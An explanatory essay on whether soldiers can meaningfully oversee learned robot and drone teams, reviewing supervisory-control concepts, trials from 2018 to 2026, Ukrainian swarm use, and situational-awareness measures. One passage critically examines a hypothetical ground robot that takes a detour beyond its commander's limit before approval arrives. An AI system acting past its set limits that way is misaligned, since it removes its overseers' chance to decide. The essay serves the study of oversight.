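# Human oversight of learned robot teams that work alongside soldiers

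## What are soldiers overseeing, and when is oversight meaningful?

Armies are testing air and ground robots that work alongside soldiers. They want a group of robots to divide the work among themselves while one person or a small crew supervises. Human oversight of such a group means watching what the robots do and keeping the power to change it. Oversight becomes harder when part of the robots' behaviour comes from machine learning, where a computer works out the rules from data or simulated practice instead of an engineer writing them.

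In a hypothetical mission, a platoon leader behind a low ridge uses a tablet to oversee six small drones and two ground robots searching a village of about forty houses. The leader has drawn a boundary around the village and told the robots to look into every street and courtyard and report any people. The ground robots carry machine guns but may not fire without permission. The robots coordinate the rest among themselves. When one drone flies back with a low battery, nearby drones search its remaining houses. One ground robot waits at a corner until the other has passed down the lane. In twenty minutes, riflemen will walk into the village, relying on what the robots have and have not found.

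The village scenario is invented, but most of its parts exist. *The robots are coming* (Defense News, 2024) describes a March 2024 exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in which US soldiers attacked a mock village behind scouting drones, ground vehicles firing machine guns and a four-legged robot that sent back video. In spring 2026, a rifle company of the 101st Airborne Division practised breaking into a fortified position at Fort Polk, Louisiana. It launched 25 one-way attack drones and sent two ground robots in ahead of its soldiers, according to DefenseScoop and to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026).

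Only the ratio of people to machines is invented. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes the US Army's first experimental robot platoon, whose ground section had nine soldiers for three armed robots and two robot dogs. A soldier drove each dog remotely, and the scouting drones either had a remote pilot or flew between set waypoints. When one leader has eight robots that organise themselves, oversight depends much more on what that leader can see and do.

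### Sharing a task with robots

In manned-unmanned teaming, soldiers or crewed vehicles work on one task with uncrewed air or ground vehicles. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that "human-machine teaming" often means the same thing. The term covers very different divisions of labour. The U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024) reports a July 2024 exercise in which a platoon used two crewed control vehicles to run four robotic vehicles, and found that it needed a third control vehicle. The village search is also manned-unmanned teaming, but its robots coordinate with one another, so they also form a team of their own. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drones in disaster response, defines a swarm as a group with no central coordinator, in which each drone follows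 fairly simple local rules and complex group behaviour results.

The platoon leader's job is supervisory control of the eight machines, without steering any of them. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided supervisory control into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists them in order: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the outcome to plan better next time. In the village, the leader plans by studying the map, instructs the robots by drawing the boundary, then monitors them during the search and intervenes if necessary. In the fifth role, it is the leader who learns, whether or not the robots do.

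Chen and colleagues add that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instruction were. Much of oversight therefore happens before the drones take off. If the leader forgets to mark the school as off limits, someone has to catch the mistake later, with less time.

### What the robots may have learned

In robotics, a policy is the rule a robot uses, many times a second, to choose its next action from what it senses. Roboticists write it as *a* = π(*o*), where π is the policy, *o* the observation and *a* the action. Six drones with the same policy can still act differently because each has a different view. Predicting what the team will do therefore requires knowing both the policy and what each robot currently sees.

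An engineer can write a policy by hand. A programmed tactic for the village might send each drone to the nearest unsearched house and, when two drones come within twenty metres of each other, make the one with the higher number wait. Anyone who can read the code can look up why drone five is hovering. With a learned policy, the engineer instead writes a score, such as points for reaching a goal and penalties for collisions. Training then adjusts a large set of numbers until the robots score well, and the finished rule exists only as those numbers.

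In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained up to 512 simulated robot dogs together in crowded, obstacle-filled spaces. Each dog had one forward-facing depth camera and its own goal, with no map and no messages from the others. They then loaded the policy onto six real robots without further training and sent two teams of three across a narrow bridge from opposite ends. The teams changed places safely. Across the experiments, the robots gave way to the right when they met head-on and paused in open ground before a bottleneck, though nobody had programmed them to do either. A supervisor could learn the keep-right habit by watching the robots, but could not have looked it up beforehand and would have no written statement of when it stops holding.

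Programmed teams can surprise people too. For decades, simple local rules written by hand have produced flocking and other group behaviour in simulations and small robots. Someone who can read each rule may still not foresee what forty robots following those rules will do together.

"Learned" can refer to any of three layers in the same machine:

- Recognising objects: whether the shape in the doorway is a person, and whether the person is holding a rifle or a rake.
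- Moving a single robot: keeping balance on rubble, flying through a window without touching the frame.
- Coordinating the team: which robot goes where, which one gives way, which one takes over when another drops out.

The layers come in any combination. A drone can use a learned person-detector while flying a search pattern that an engineer set by hand, and many so-called AI drones do no more than that. Failures in each layer also look different to the platoon leader. A recognition error puts a wrong label on one house. A movement error usually leaves a robot stuck against a wall, which is easy to spot. When coordination fails, all eight robots may be working perfectly while the lane behind the mosque goes unsearched, and no single camera shows the fault.

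The layers are also not always separate. Zhang and colleagues' robots have one policy that turns camera images and a goal into a desired speed and direction, and a second that turns these into leg movements. They have no separate team layer. Giving way and pausing are part of the navigation policy, because the robots learned to navigate in a crowd. Policies that the researchers trained on a single robot did badly when used on many robots together. *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) describes a policy built for group coordination. It controlled 29-gram indoor drones and larger outdoor ones in obstacle courses, races, patrols, formations and exploration, with no retraining between tasks. In simulated obstacle courses with 10 to 100 drones, it succeeded 96 to 100 per cent of the time. So learned coordination on real machines exists, at least in research settings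 with no enemy present.

Both of these systems adapt only in the weakest of three senses, which is that the team reacts to events. If a drone leaves, the others close the gap, but the policy stays the same. In the second sense, engineers may retrain the team between missions, using recordings from one mission to produce a new version for the next. In the third, the team may learn during a mission, so that the policy changes while the robots are out. *Flying by Inference* (2026) mentions drones that learn by interacting with simulators or real environments, but practice in a real environment is still training if it stops before the mission starts.

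For the platoon leader these are three different problems. A team that only reacts stays the same from one mission to the next, so the leader's experience with it accumulates. After retraining, the team may no longer have the habits the leader had come to know. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on weapons that act partly or wholly by themselves, anticipates retraining. It requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and then to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of a change that sends a system back for testing. If the team learns during the mission, there is no pause in which to run such a test, and by the end of the search the leader would be supervising a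 policy that nobody had examined. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so of the eight machines in the village it applies only to the two with guns.

### Knowing what is happening, and having a say in it

A person's grasp of events is usually called situational awareness. The standard account, which goes back to the psychologist Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a paper on military testing, describes level 2 as comprehension, which means combining pieces of information and judging how they relate to the operator's goals. It describes level 3 as projection, which means forecasting what comes next.

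Suppose drone four stops above a courtyard. A leader who notices this has level 1 awareness. Level 2 is understanding why it stopped. It may have found someone, it may be giving way to drone two, or its link may have dropped. Level 3 is seeing that if it stays there, the other drones will spread out to cover its streets, and the north side will be thinly covered when the riflemen arrive. A map with eight moving icons readily gives the leader level 1. Levels 2 and 3 require some idea of how the team decides what to do, and a learned coordination policy has no readable rule to start from.

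Two further terms describe how much control a person has over an action. A person in the loop must approve the action before it happens, while a person on the loop can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale of automation that puts these at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. If a leader is distracted and doesn't respond in time, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

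One person can have different degrees of control over the same team. Our platoon leader is in the loop for the machine guns and on the loop for where the ground robots drive. The leader may have no say in how the drones divide up the streets unless the tablet shows the plan and lets the leader change it.

American policy applies the terms to weapons and defines them by who picks the target. The Congressional Research Service equates "in the loop" with the Department of Defense's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, where the operator can break off an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Semi-autonomous weapons include homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided that the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view. Whether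 an operator is in the loop therefore depends partly on how soldiers use the weapon, not just on its hardware. These definitions date from January 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, so later wording may differ. People also routinely mix up the categories, as Just Security points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

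### A test for meaningful oversight

A person can be in or on the loop without making any difference. Longo warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions they need to interrupt or disagree. A stricter standard is needed, under which oversight is meaningful when the person in charge knows enough about what the robots are doing, has the authority to change it, and can act in time to change the result.

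The test adapts *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which examines when a human supervisor of an AI system actually reduces risk. The paper names four conditions: power to affect the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The test keeps the knowledge condition but divides power into permission and equipment, because armies provide these through different channels and a soldier can easily have one without the other. It takes for granted that a trained soldier on duty has self-control and good intentions, which is an optimistic assumption. The paper gives the example of a supervisor of self-driving vehicles whose work is so dull that attention drifts, and a platoon leader who has not slept for two days has the same problem. In practice, such lapses in attention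 will usually show up as missing knowledge.

Definitions of "meaningful human control", a long-debated legal and policy term, include similar requirements. Hepworth and colleagues find that they commonly require an informed operator, a means to intervene and enough time to use it. They also require predictable machines and someone who is accountable. Predictability matters to the test here because it adds to the operator's knowledge. Accountability is a separate matter, since an army can hold a lieutenant responsible for something the lieutenant had no chance to prevent.

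Each condition can fail in the village while the other two hold.

Meaningful oversight first requires knowledge of what the robots are doing. The drones have drifted south, where there is more movement to look at, and none has visited the lane behind the mosque. The leader has full authority over the team and fifteen minutes to act, and could send a drone back with one tap. But the leader does not tap, because the tablet shows eight healthy robots and a search that is 95 per cent complete. A reassuring display can do more harm here than a blank one. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation experiment in which an automated fault-diagnosis aid was occasionally wrong, and about half of the participants made a wrong diagnosis by following it.

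A leader who can see the danger and has a working halt button also needs the authority to use it. Suppose drone video shows a lieutenant that there are children in a courtyard, and a ground robot is due to drive through it in two minutes. For this operation, the company commander has taken direct control of the ground robots, ordered that nobody else stop them, and is not answering the radio. A brave lieutenant might press the button anyway, but if oversight depends on disobeying orders, authority has still been wrongly assigned. This arrangement is plausible. In Young and Winstead's platoon, the robots operated under guidance from a company or battalion commander, depending on whom the platoon was supporting, and leaders could attach the air or ground element to another unit.

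In the third case the leader knows what is happening and is allowed to act, but has too little time. The ground robot is moving at two metres a second and is six metres from the courtyard gate when the alert appears, so it will reach the gate in three seconds. If the leader needs one second to notice the alert and two to understand the situation, and the command takes another second to arrive, the robot will already be through the gate. If the alert appears at twenty metres instead, the same leader has ten seconds and can stop the robot in time. Whether someone can act in time depends on the robot's speed and how early the warning comes at least as much as on the supervisor's reflexes.

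If the communication link is broken, a soldier can't stop the robots, however much warning there is. Defense News reported that the Army jammed its own signals at Fort Irwin and a friendly drone swarm fell out of the sky. A halt button whose signal doesn't reach the robots is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, an option that only seems to give influence.

A failure in one condition can also weaken another. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure can take away knowledge as well as power, since a person with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it in time. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. A glance every few minutes may be enough for drones photographing roofs, but it will not be enough for a robot with a machine gun near a school.

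Hepworth and colleagues would object that this is the wrong place to look for oversight. They argue that constant readiness to intervene sacrifices the speed that makes autonomous machines worth having, and that a commander should instead direct them like human subordinates, by stating the purpose, setting limits and letting them get on with it. This is a strong argument. The platoon leader exercised real authority by drawing the boundary before the search, when there was time to think, and that boundary can satisfy the test without anyone touching the tablet again.

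But it satisfies the test only while the robots stay within the limits, and a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues shows how they can go beyond them. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital on a ground robot and orders it to report, with a recommendation, before taking any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the robot's message does not get through, and it goes ahead based on its interpretation of the commander's wider purpose. Approval arrives after the detour has begun. Hepworth and colleagues present this as delegation working well, and it did work well for the casualty. Under the three-part test, though, the commander's approval does not count as oversight of the decision to start the detour, because the robot had set off before the commander knew there was a choice to make.

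## What have soldiers tried in the field, and how much of it was learned?

The US Army measured its early trials of armed robots more thoroughly than its recent ones, though the early robots did very little by themselves. In 2018 and 2020, crews aimed and fired a robot's weapon by remote control, and Army researchers published the crews' scores. In 2026, some operators ran three drones at once, but most of the public information about those trials comes from press releases and reporters' visits. Where anyone has said which part of a machine was learned, it was nearly always the part that recognises objects.

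### Armed robots with large crews

The Army's Wingman programme paired a crewed Humvee with an uncrewed one that carried a gun. In October 2018 a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines became the first troops to operate it, during a week on a range at Fort Benning, Georgia. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) lists five posts for that single robot: a driver for the crewed vehicle, a commander, an operator for a long-range scouting sensor, someone to drive the robot and someone to aim its gun. An engineer drove the crewed vehicle, and the troops filled the other four posts.

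The robot could follow a route that its operator had marked on a touchscreen, or the operator could steer it with a gamepad. Its software was also meant to turn the gun towards a target that a crew member had marked and keep it aimed there. Both crews used this feature in a simulator and wanted it on the range, but it aimed the real gun inaccurately. It stayed off, and the gunners aimed by hand through a camera. Firing the gun took two people, a commander to authorise each engagement and a gunner to pull the trigger. If any of the targeting software was learned, the firing runs did not test it.

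Each run had seven engagements, each worth up to 100 points, and evaluators exposed the targets for 50 seconds at a time. On the last day the soldiers scored 677 out of 700 without ammunition and 563 with it, while the Marines scored 579 and 327. Driving cannot explain the drop, because a safety memo forbade live fire on the move and the robot was stationary with its wheels chocked. Two crews are too few to show how much live ammunition usually lowers scores, but the fault log gives some of the reasons. The gun jumped upwards three times while the soldiers' gunner was pulling the trigger, and once it fired at such a high angle that the engagement ended in a ceasefire. In the Marines' run, the gun kept firing after the gunner had released the safety switch.

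That last fault was a failure of oversight in a very simple setting. Five people were watching one stationary robot, and the person at the controls had the authority and a reason to stop it, but the equipment did not respond. The Marines had also lost contact with their robot during a practice run the day before. The screen showed that the link was down but not what to do about it. Crew members said that losing the link damaged their trust in the system.

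When researchers asked, nobody in the crew reported being overloaded with information, and the robot's driver often had too little to do. One person could perhaps have taken on more of the work, but the test lasted a week and used one robot and scripted targets, and most of the crew's attention went into making the equipment function.

By the summer of 2020 the Army had moved to tracked vehicles and smaller crews. At Fort Carson, Colorado, a platoon from the 4th Infantry Division used modified Bradley fighting vehicles to control robots converted from old armoured carriers. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes twelve trained soldiers. Eight drove the robots or fired the robots' guns, or two people per robot crew, and the other four crewed the control vehicles.

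Four robot crews fired seven engagements each, and a crew needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify on an engagement. They qualified on 23 of the 28. Three crews scored at least 600 points out of 700. The newest crew scored 299 because it was slow to spot targets and then slow to fire at them.

The same soldiers rated the robots poorly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers gave an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous capability. The gunners gave higher averages, 3.50 and 2.00, but every average was below the neutral score of 4. Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training on the automated features. They did this because the robots had technical faults and a safety limit kept them slow in autonomous mode.

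The good gunnery scores therefore show that two people can fire a robot's gun accurately by remote control. They show much less about whether people can supervise a robot that acts by itself, because the crews avoided letting it do so. A researcher who had only the scores would have missed this and concluded that the partnership was going well.

Brewer and colleagues also noticed that the gunners marked down the robot's self-driving ability although they had never used it, and suspected that the gunners had picked up the drivers' opinion. If so, a colleague's bad experience with a machine can lower a supervisor's trust in it. In the four firing runs that the researchers transcribed, words such as "look" and "saw" made up 6 to 8 per cent of what crews said in a typical run and about 4 per cent in the lowest-scoring run. Four runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense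 because crew members depend on one another to describe what a distant camera shows.

AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*, however, quotes Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the Army's programme for new combat vehicles, calling the experiment 100 per cent successful because officials had learned from it. Any experiment could meet that standard. Coffman also called a target-recognition system "trained on synthetic data", meaning artificial examples, a leap ahead, but gave no accuracy figure. This is the earliest trial covered here in which an official identified a learned component. The robots drove themselves to a waypoint and used sensors to avoid ditches, but the head of the Army's ground vehicle centre admitted that those sensors could not tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep.

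A sergeant at Fort Carson explained that someone driving a Humvee feels it sink into sand or start to tip, but someone controlling a robot from another vehicle does not. Soldiers also wanted to hear what the robot heard, since engine noise could give it away at an observation post. These gaps in the most basic level of situational awareness appeared with two people watching a single robot.

### One operator, several drones

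The trials of 2026 reversed the ratio of operators to drones. In January, at Camp Blanding in Florida, a single operator sent a group of armed drones against a column of inflatable tanks. Published accounts disagree on the date and the number of drones. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), which relies on a defence official and a Pentagon video, gives 8 January and four drones, one of which led the other three to their targets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), which relies on a press release from Auterion, the company whose software ran the drones, gives 13 January and three drones.

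The numbers agree if Auterion counted only the drones that hit something and left out the leader. The dates are five days apart, which is harder to explain. One may be wrong, or there may have been two firings at the range. Either way, both accounts support the claim that in the first half of January, one person directed a group in which three drones struck three targets at nearly the same time.

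According to Auterion, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of weapons. Software then navigated, kept the drones in formation and out of each other's way, and guided them onto the targets. Neither account gives the time between the authorisation and the explosions, or mentions whether the operator could still have called off one drone and let the other two continue. When DefenseScoop asked about AI, the official did not specify whether or how the drones had used it.

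Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, announced after the test that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete". The evidence is that three drones hit their targets on a range. Nobody published anything about the operator's workload or understanding of events. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose drone association helped run the demonstration, was more careful. Ecelbarger expected commanders to face much larger ratios, possibly hundreds of drones, and told DefenseScoop that how to handle them remained an open question.

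In June, Australian, British and American soldiers tried a search mission much closer to the one in the village. It was part of three weeks of experiments on Salisbury Plain in southern England under AUKUS, the three countries' defence pact. Operators gave the drones an area and a type of mission and launched up to six at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, a drone operator, said the drones flew to the location, divided it into parts, scanned them and sent pictures back to the operator's device (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). He called the software "pretty simple". It is unclear from the official account whether one person looked after all six drones or several operators shared them.

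The learned part of the system in this trial was target recognition. The drones had to find targets among trees in almost constant rain, and their recognition models improved through what the department calls repeated cycles of identification and confirmation. Typically, in such a cycle, the model marks something in a picture as a vehicle, a person says whether it is one, and engineers use the answers to train the next version. Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's defence science agency, said the partners could retrain models in the field and quickly swap them with one another.

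Because the operator's answers become training data, a mistake can affect more than the one picture it would affect in an ordinary search. If a tired operator confirms that a fallen trunk is a vehicle, later models, including one that another army is about to borrow, may learn to mistake fallen trunks for vehicles. An operator who both checks a system's output and supplies its training data is no longer an independent check on it. Retraining can also make the drones behave differently from what soldiers have come to expect.

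The trial ended with a series of missions to assess how effective the operators were and where the technology reached its limits. The subject needs this kind of evidence, but the department published no scores. It said the models got better at finding targets but gave no detection rate or count of false alarms.

A month later, more than 8,500 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division went to Fort Irwin for Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise against a live opposing force. One cavalry troop had 11 drones, including three linked by swarm software. In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), the troop's commander, Captain Dominic Sparkling, said that one operator could fly all three, which freed other soldiers for different tasks.

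The reporter also asked how people and software shared the targeting. Two manufacturers described a human in or on the loop, and one of them, Anduril, said the military had required a human in the loop for its Bolt-M attack drone. The soldiers thought the distinction did not matter. They looked at the video or thermal image and decided what they were seeing and whether to strike it. Some of the drones could track a target automatically or fly home after losing their connection, but the soldier controlled everything else.

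The distinction can matter, but it made little difference to these soldiers because their machines proposed very little. Someone who finds the target, identifies it and orders the strike has nothing to approve or veto. The distinction would have begun to matter if the three linked drones had proposed a target of their own while their operator was looking at a different screen.

The soldiers needed a usable picture from the drones. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew the Bolt-M, wanted better optics for judging targets. Jammers made the video unsteady until operators flew the drones above them, and drones overheated or lost their link behind ridges. Commanders kept the manufacturers out of the training area, so soldiers had to manage with what they knew. This makes the exercise more realistic than most, although one manufacturer complained that its staff had very little time to train the operators.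 The Army's test command collected soldiers' comments and matched them with digital logs, mainly to evaluate a new command network. When DefenseScoop asked what the exercise had shown about that network, the test command had no results to share yet.

At Fort Bragg in August, engineers practised one of the most dangerous jobs in ground combat, clearing a lane through mines and obstacles under fire. In *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*, the Army's own account, Allums (2026) describes soldiers drawing digital routes and sending self-driving pickup trucks to make the breach. A turret on another truck tracked incoming drones by sound and sight, and a person had to authorise it to fire. Allums reports that it locked on to drones and shot them down within seconds, but does not say whether that time included the person's decision, which would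 have been very quick if it did.

The Army's account also mentions drone swarms. *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (Axios, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of small drones leaving a container one after the other, and Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, adds that soldiers had planned their flight routes. Drones can launch in sequence and follow planned routes without coordinating among themselves. Axios also describes contractors working beside the soldiers, and a Safe Pro AI crew using algorithms to search aerial images for mines. Such software is usually learned, so recognition was probably the learned layer again. Nobody published how many vehicles each soldier supervised, how often the mine-finding software was wrong or how long a breach took.

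Little is public about the year's last trial, held on 12 November at the Grafenwoehr training area in Germany. One drone dropped smoke on a target, and a launcher on a ground robot then launched other drones that struck it "autonomously", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). An Army weapons development centre ran the demonstration, and paratroopers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade took part by flying a different drone by hand for a separate strike. The article does not explain who chose the target for the autonomous strike, who approved the strike or who could have stopped it. The demonstration shows that the Army can launch drones from a robot and hit a target, but it cannot count as a test of oversight by soldiers.

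### Swarms in combat

Ukraine has gone further than any of these trials, because its soldiers use coordinated drones against an enemy. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from a local company, Swarmer, in attacks for much of the previous year. According to To Vima's version of the article, *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, analysts called this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Changed Warfare Forever With AI-Guided Attack Drone Swarms* reports more than one hundred such operations by that time. Units commonly flew three drones together, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs.

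Drone swarms reduced the number of people needed, but by less than the word "swarm" suggests. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that a crew of three (a planner, a navigator and an operator) replaced nine people. That is still one person per drone in the common formation.

According to Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, the operator marks out an area to search and commands the drones to attack once they have found the target. The reconnaissance drone identifies the target and plots a route, and the bombers choose the exact moment to release their bombs. His description does not make clear when the operator gives the order to attack. The operator may wait until the drones report a target, and so judge the actual target, or may give the order in advance and judge only the area and the kind of target.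 Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* gives the company's position that humans approve the strikes, which fits the first reading better.

Even then, the bombers choose when to release their bombs. If a medic reaches the trench after the operator has approved the attack, the approval is based on outdated information. Whether the operator still has meaningful oversight depends on how much time is left, whether the video is still coming through and whether the drones will respond to an order to stop. In the early missions, traffic between the drones overloaded the network.

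*Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian military outlet Militarnyi, applies the term only to drones that exchange information and redistribute tasks when some of them are lost. A hundred drones that take off together and follow preset routes are a large salvo, as in most Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Militarnyi credits Swarmer's system with some of these swarm abilities, in groups of three, eight or even 25 drones, but concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine yet uses swarms on a large scale.

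Multi-drone control has also spread to supply flights. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes for a group of cargo drones and keeps them from colliding. The drones fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones with a click and steers by hand only in the final minutes of the mission. Because the drones take off one after another, those minutes need not overlap. This is a sensible way to divide one person's attention, as long as delays don't cause two drones to arrive at the same time.

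The ministry adds that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system. The increase matters to the soldiers who received the supplies, but the ministry gives no comparison unit, and the number of available drones, the weather or the fighting may have changed in the same month. The delivery count also doesn't measure how well operators understood the flights, since an operator could double deliveries while understanding less about each flight.

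### Where the learning is

The table below shows what is public about each case. "Not stated" means that the published accounts do not specify, so a learned part may still exist.

| Trial or use | People and robots | Learned layer | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingman, 2018 | Five people, one robot | Not stated | Gunnery scores, faults, crew comments |
| Fort Carson, 2020 | Two people per robot, plus control-vehicle crews | Recognition | Gunnery scores, trust ratings |
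| Camp Blanding, January 2026 | One operator, three striking drones and a leader | Not stated | Targets hit |
| Salisbury Plain, June 2026 | Up to six drones per launch | Recognition | None |
| Project Convergence, July 2026 | One operator, three linked drones | Not stated | None on oversight |
| Fort Bragg, August 2026 | Not stated | Probably recognition | None |
| Grafenwoehr, November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Target hit |
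| Swarmer in Ukraine | Three people, often three drones | Not stated | Number of operations |

No row identifies a learned coordination policy, though Swarmer comes closest. Ukraine's Arms Monitor relays a report that more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 have informed the company's software and machine-learning models. The number of missions does not show whether those models decide which drone attacks first, or only recognise trenches or help a drone navigate without satellite signals.

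Engineers can produce most of the group behaviour in these trials without any learning. For the search on Salisbury Plain, a program can cut a rectangular sector into six strips, send each drone to the nearest free strip and have it fly back and forth. When drone four drops out, the program divides the rest of its strip between drones three and five. Every step follows a written rule, though to the soldier with the tablet the group appears to have reorganised itself intelligently. Written rules can also make three drones follow a leader and keep cargo routes from crossing.

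This does not prove that the armies used such rules, because a company may have trained part of its coordination software without saying so. But calling a system a "swarm" or "autonomous" is not evidence that any of it was learned. Anyone who wants to know what a soldier was supervising has to ask about each layer separately.

The field trials have mostly given soldiers learned recognition, which is easier to check than learned coordination, and this affects what the trials can teach about oversight. Soldiers at Fort Irwin could compare a target with what they saw on the video. A supervisor can check learned recognition in the same way, at least one picture at a time, but not learned coordination.

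### The measurement that is missing

No published trial appears to have measured how well soldiers supervise a robot team with a learned coordination policy. Several projects have come close. Zhang and colleagues' robot dogs had learned to coordinate, but no soldiers were in charge of them. In its OFFSET exercises, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, measured the workload of people commanding much larger swarms, but those swarms used group tactics that engineers had prepared in advance.

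DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme has also tested trained agents in a fighter aircraft. In 2023, software that had learned by trial and error in simulation flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range manoeuvres against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. This is a clearer case of human oversight of a learned policy on a real military machine than any ground trial described here. However, the policy flew only one aircraft and did not coordinate with others. Its supervisor was a test pilot who had nothing else to look after and could feel every turn, and a platoon leader supervising eight robots on a tablet has none of these advantages. Because the pilots did not have to intervene, the flights also do not show how quickly they would have recognised a bad decision by the software.

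Armies may have better results that they have not released. The assessed missions on Salisbury Plain must have produced some kind of score, and the test command at Fort Irwin had digital logs. The lack of published results therefore does not prove that nobody has looked, but readers outside those organisations cannot check a claim that one soldier can safely supervise such a team.

The gap also means that the results from Camp Blanding and Fort Carson don't show whether people can oversee learned teams. The published accounts of Camp Blanding do not say that the team was learned, and nobody measured the oversight. The soldiers who gave low trust ratings at Fort Carson were judging slow, unreliable prototypes that they mostly drove by hand. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion has to combine laboratory experiments, simulations and trials of programmed robots, and argue that the results carry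 over to tired soldiers supervising a learned team in a real operation.

A suitable trial could have platoon leaders supervise a search like the one in the village. In some runs, researchers would arrange for the team to neglect one street, then record whether the leader noticed, how long it took, what the leader ordered and whether the drones covered the street before the riflemen arrived. Running the same search with a programmed team would show whether learning made any difference, and adding drones would show how quickly performance fell as the team grew. Much of the method already exists, because Army researchers logged faults in each run at Fort Benning and compared scores with trust at Fort Carson.

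In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under autonomous control from beyond the line of sight. Oliverio reports that the Army plans a unit assessment for early 2027.

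## How does a commander keep track of what a robot team is doing?

A platoon leader who has missed the lane behind the mosque may still feel well informed. Researchers can measure a supervisor's situational awareness by testing what the supervisor knows or by asking supervisors to rate their own awareness. The two methods can rank the same people in opposite orders, so a claim that a display improves situational awareness means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

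### Testing people or asking them

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests what people know about a simulated task as they carry it out. Researchers stop the task without warning, blank the screen, ask factual questions about what was happening, and check the answers against the simulation. The questions cover all three levels of awareness. In the village, researchers might ask which drone is over the school, why the second ground robot has stopped, and which streets will still be unsearched when the riflemen arrive.

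The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people to rate themselves once the task is over. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe the standard version, which has ten ratings from 1 to 7 in three groups. Demand (D) covers how unstable, complex and changeable the situation was. Supply (S) covers how alert the person was and how much attention they had to spare. Understanding (U) covers how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt. The score is

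SART = U − (D − S)

so it falls when the task demands more attention than the person has available.

Suppose two leaders supervise the same search, and researchers freeze it after twelve minutes to ask each leader four questions. The first leader found the search hectic and gives average ratings of 4 for understanding, 6 for demand and 4 for supply, for a SART score of 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. This leader answers three questions correctly. The second leader had a quiet search and a tidy tablet, and gives ratings of 6, 2 and 5, for a score of 6 − (2 − 5) = 9, but answers only one question correctly. The second leader therefore scores far higher on SART, while the first scores higher on SAGAT, which is based on the answers. The first leader's SART score is lower partly because they noticed the problems, which made the search more demanding.

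Researchers still use SART because soldiers can fill in its questionnaire after any exercise. SAGAT requires freezing the task to ask questions, which isn't possible with eight real robots in the middle of a mission. It also covers only what the researchers thought to ask about.

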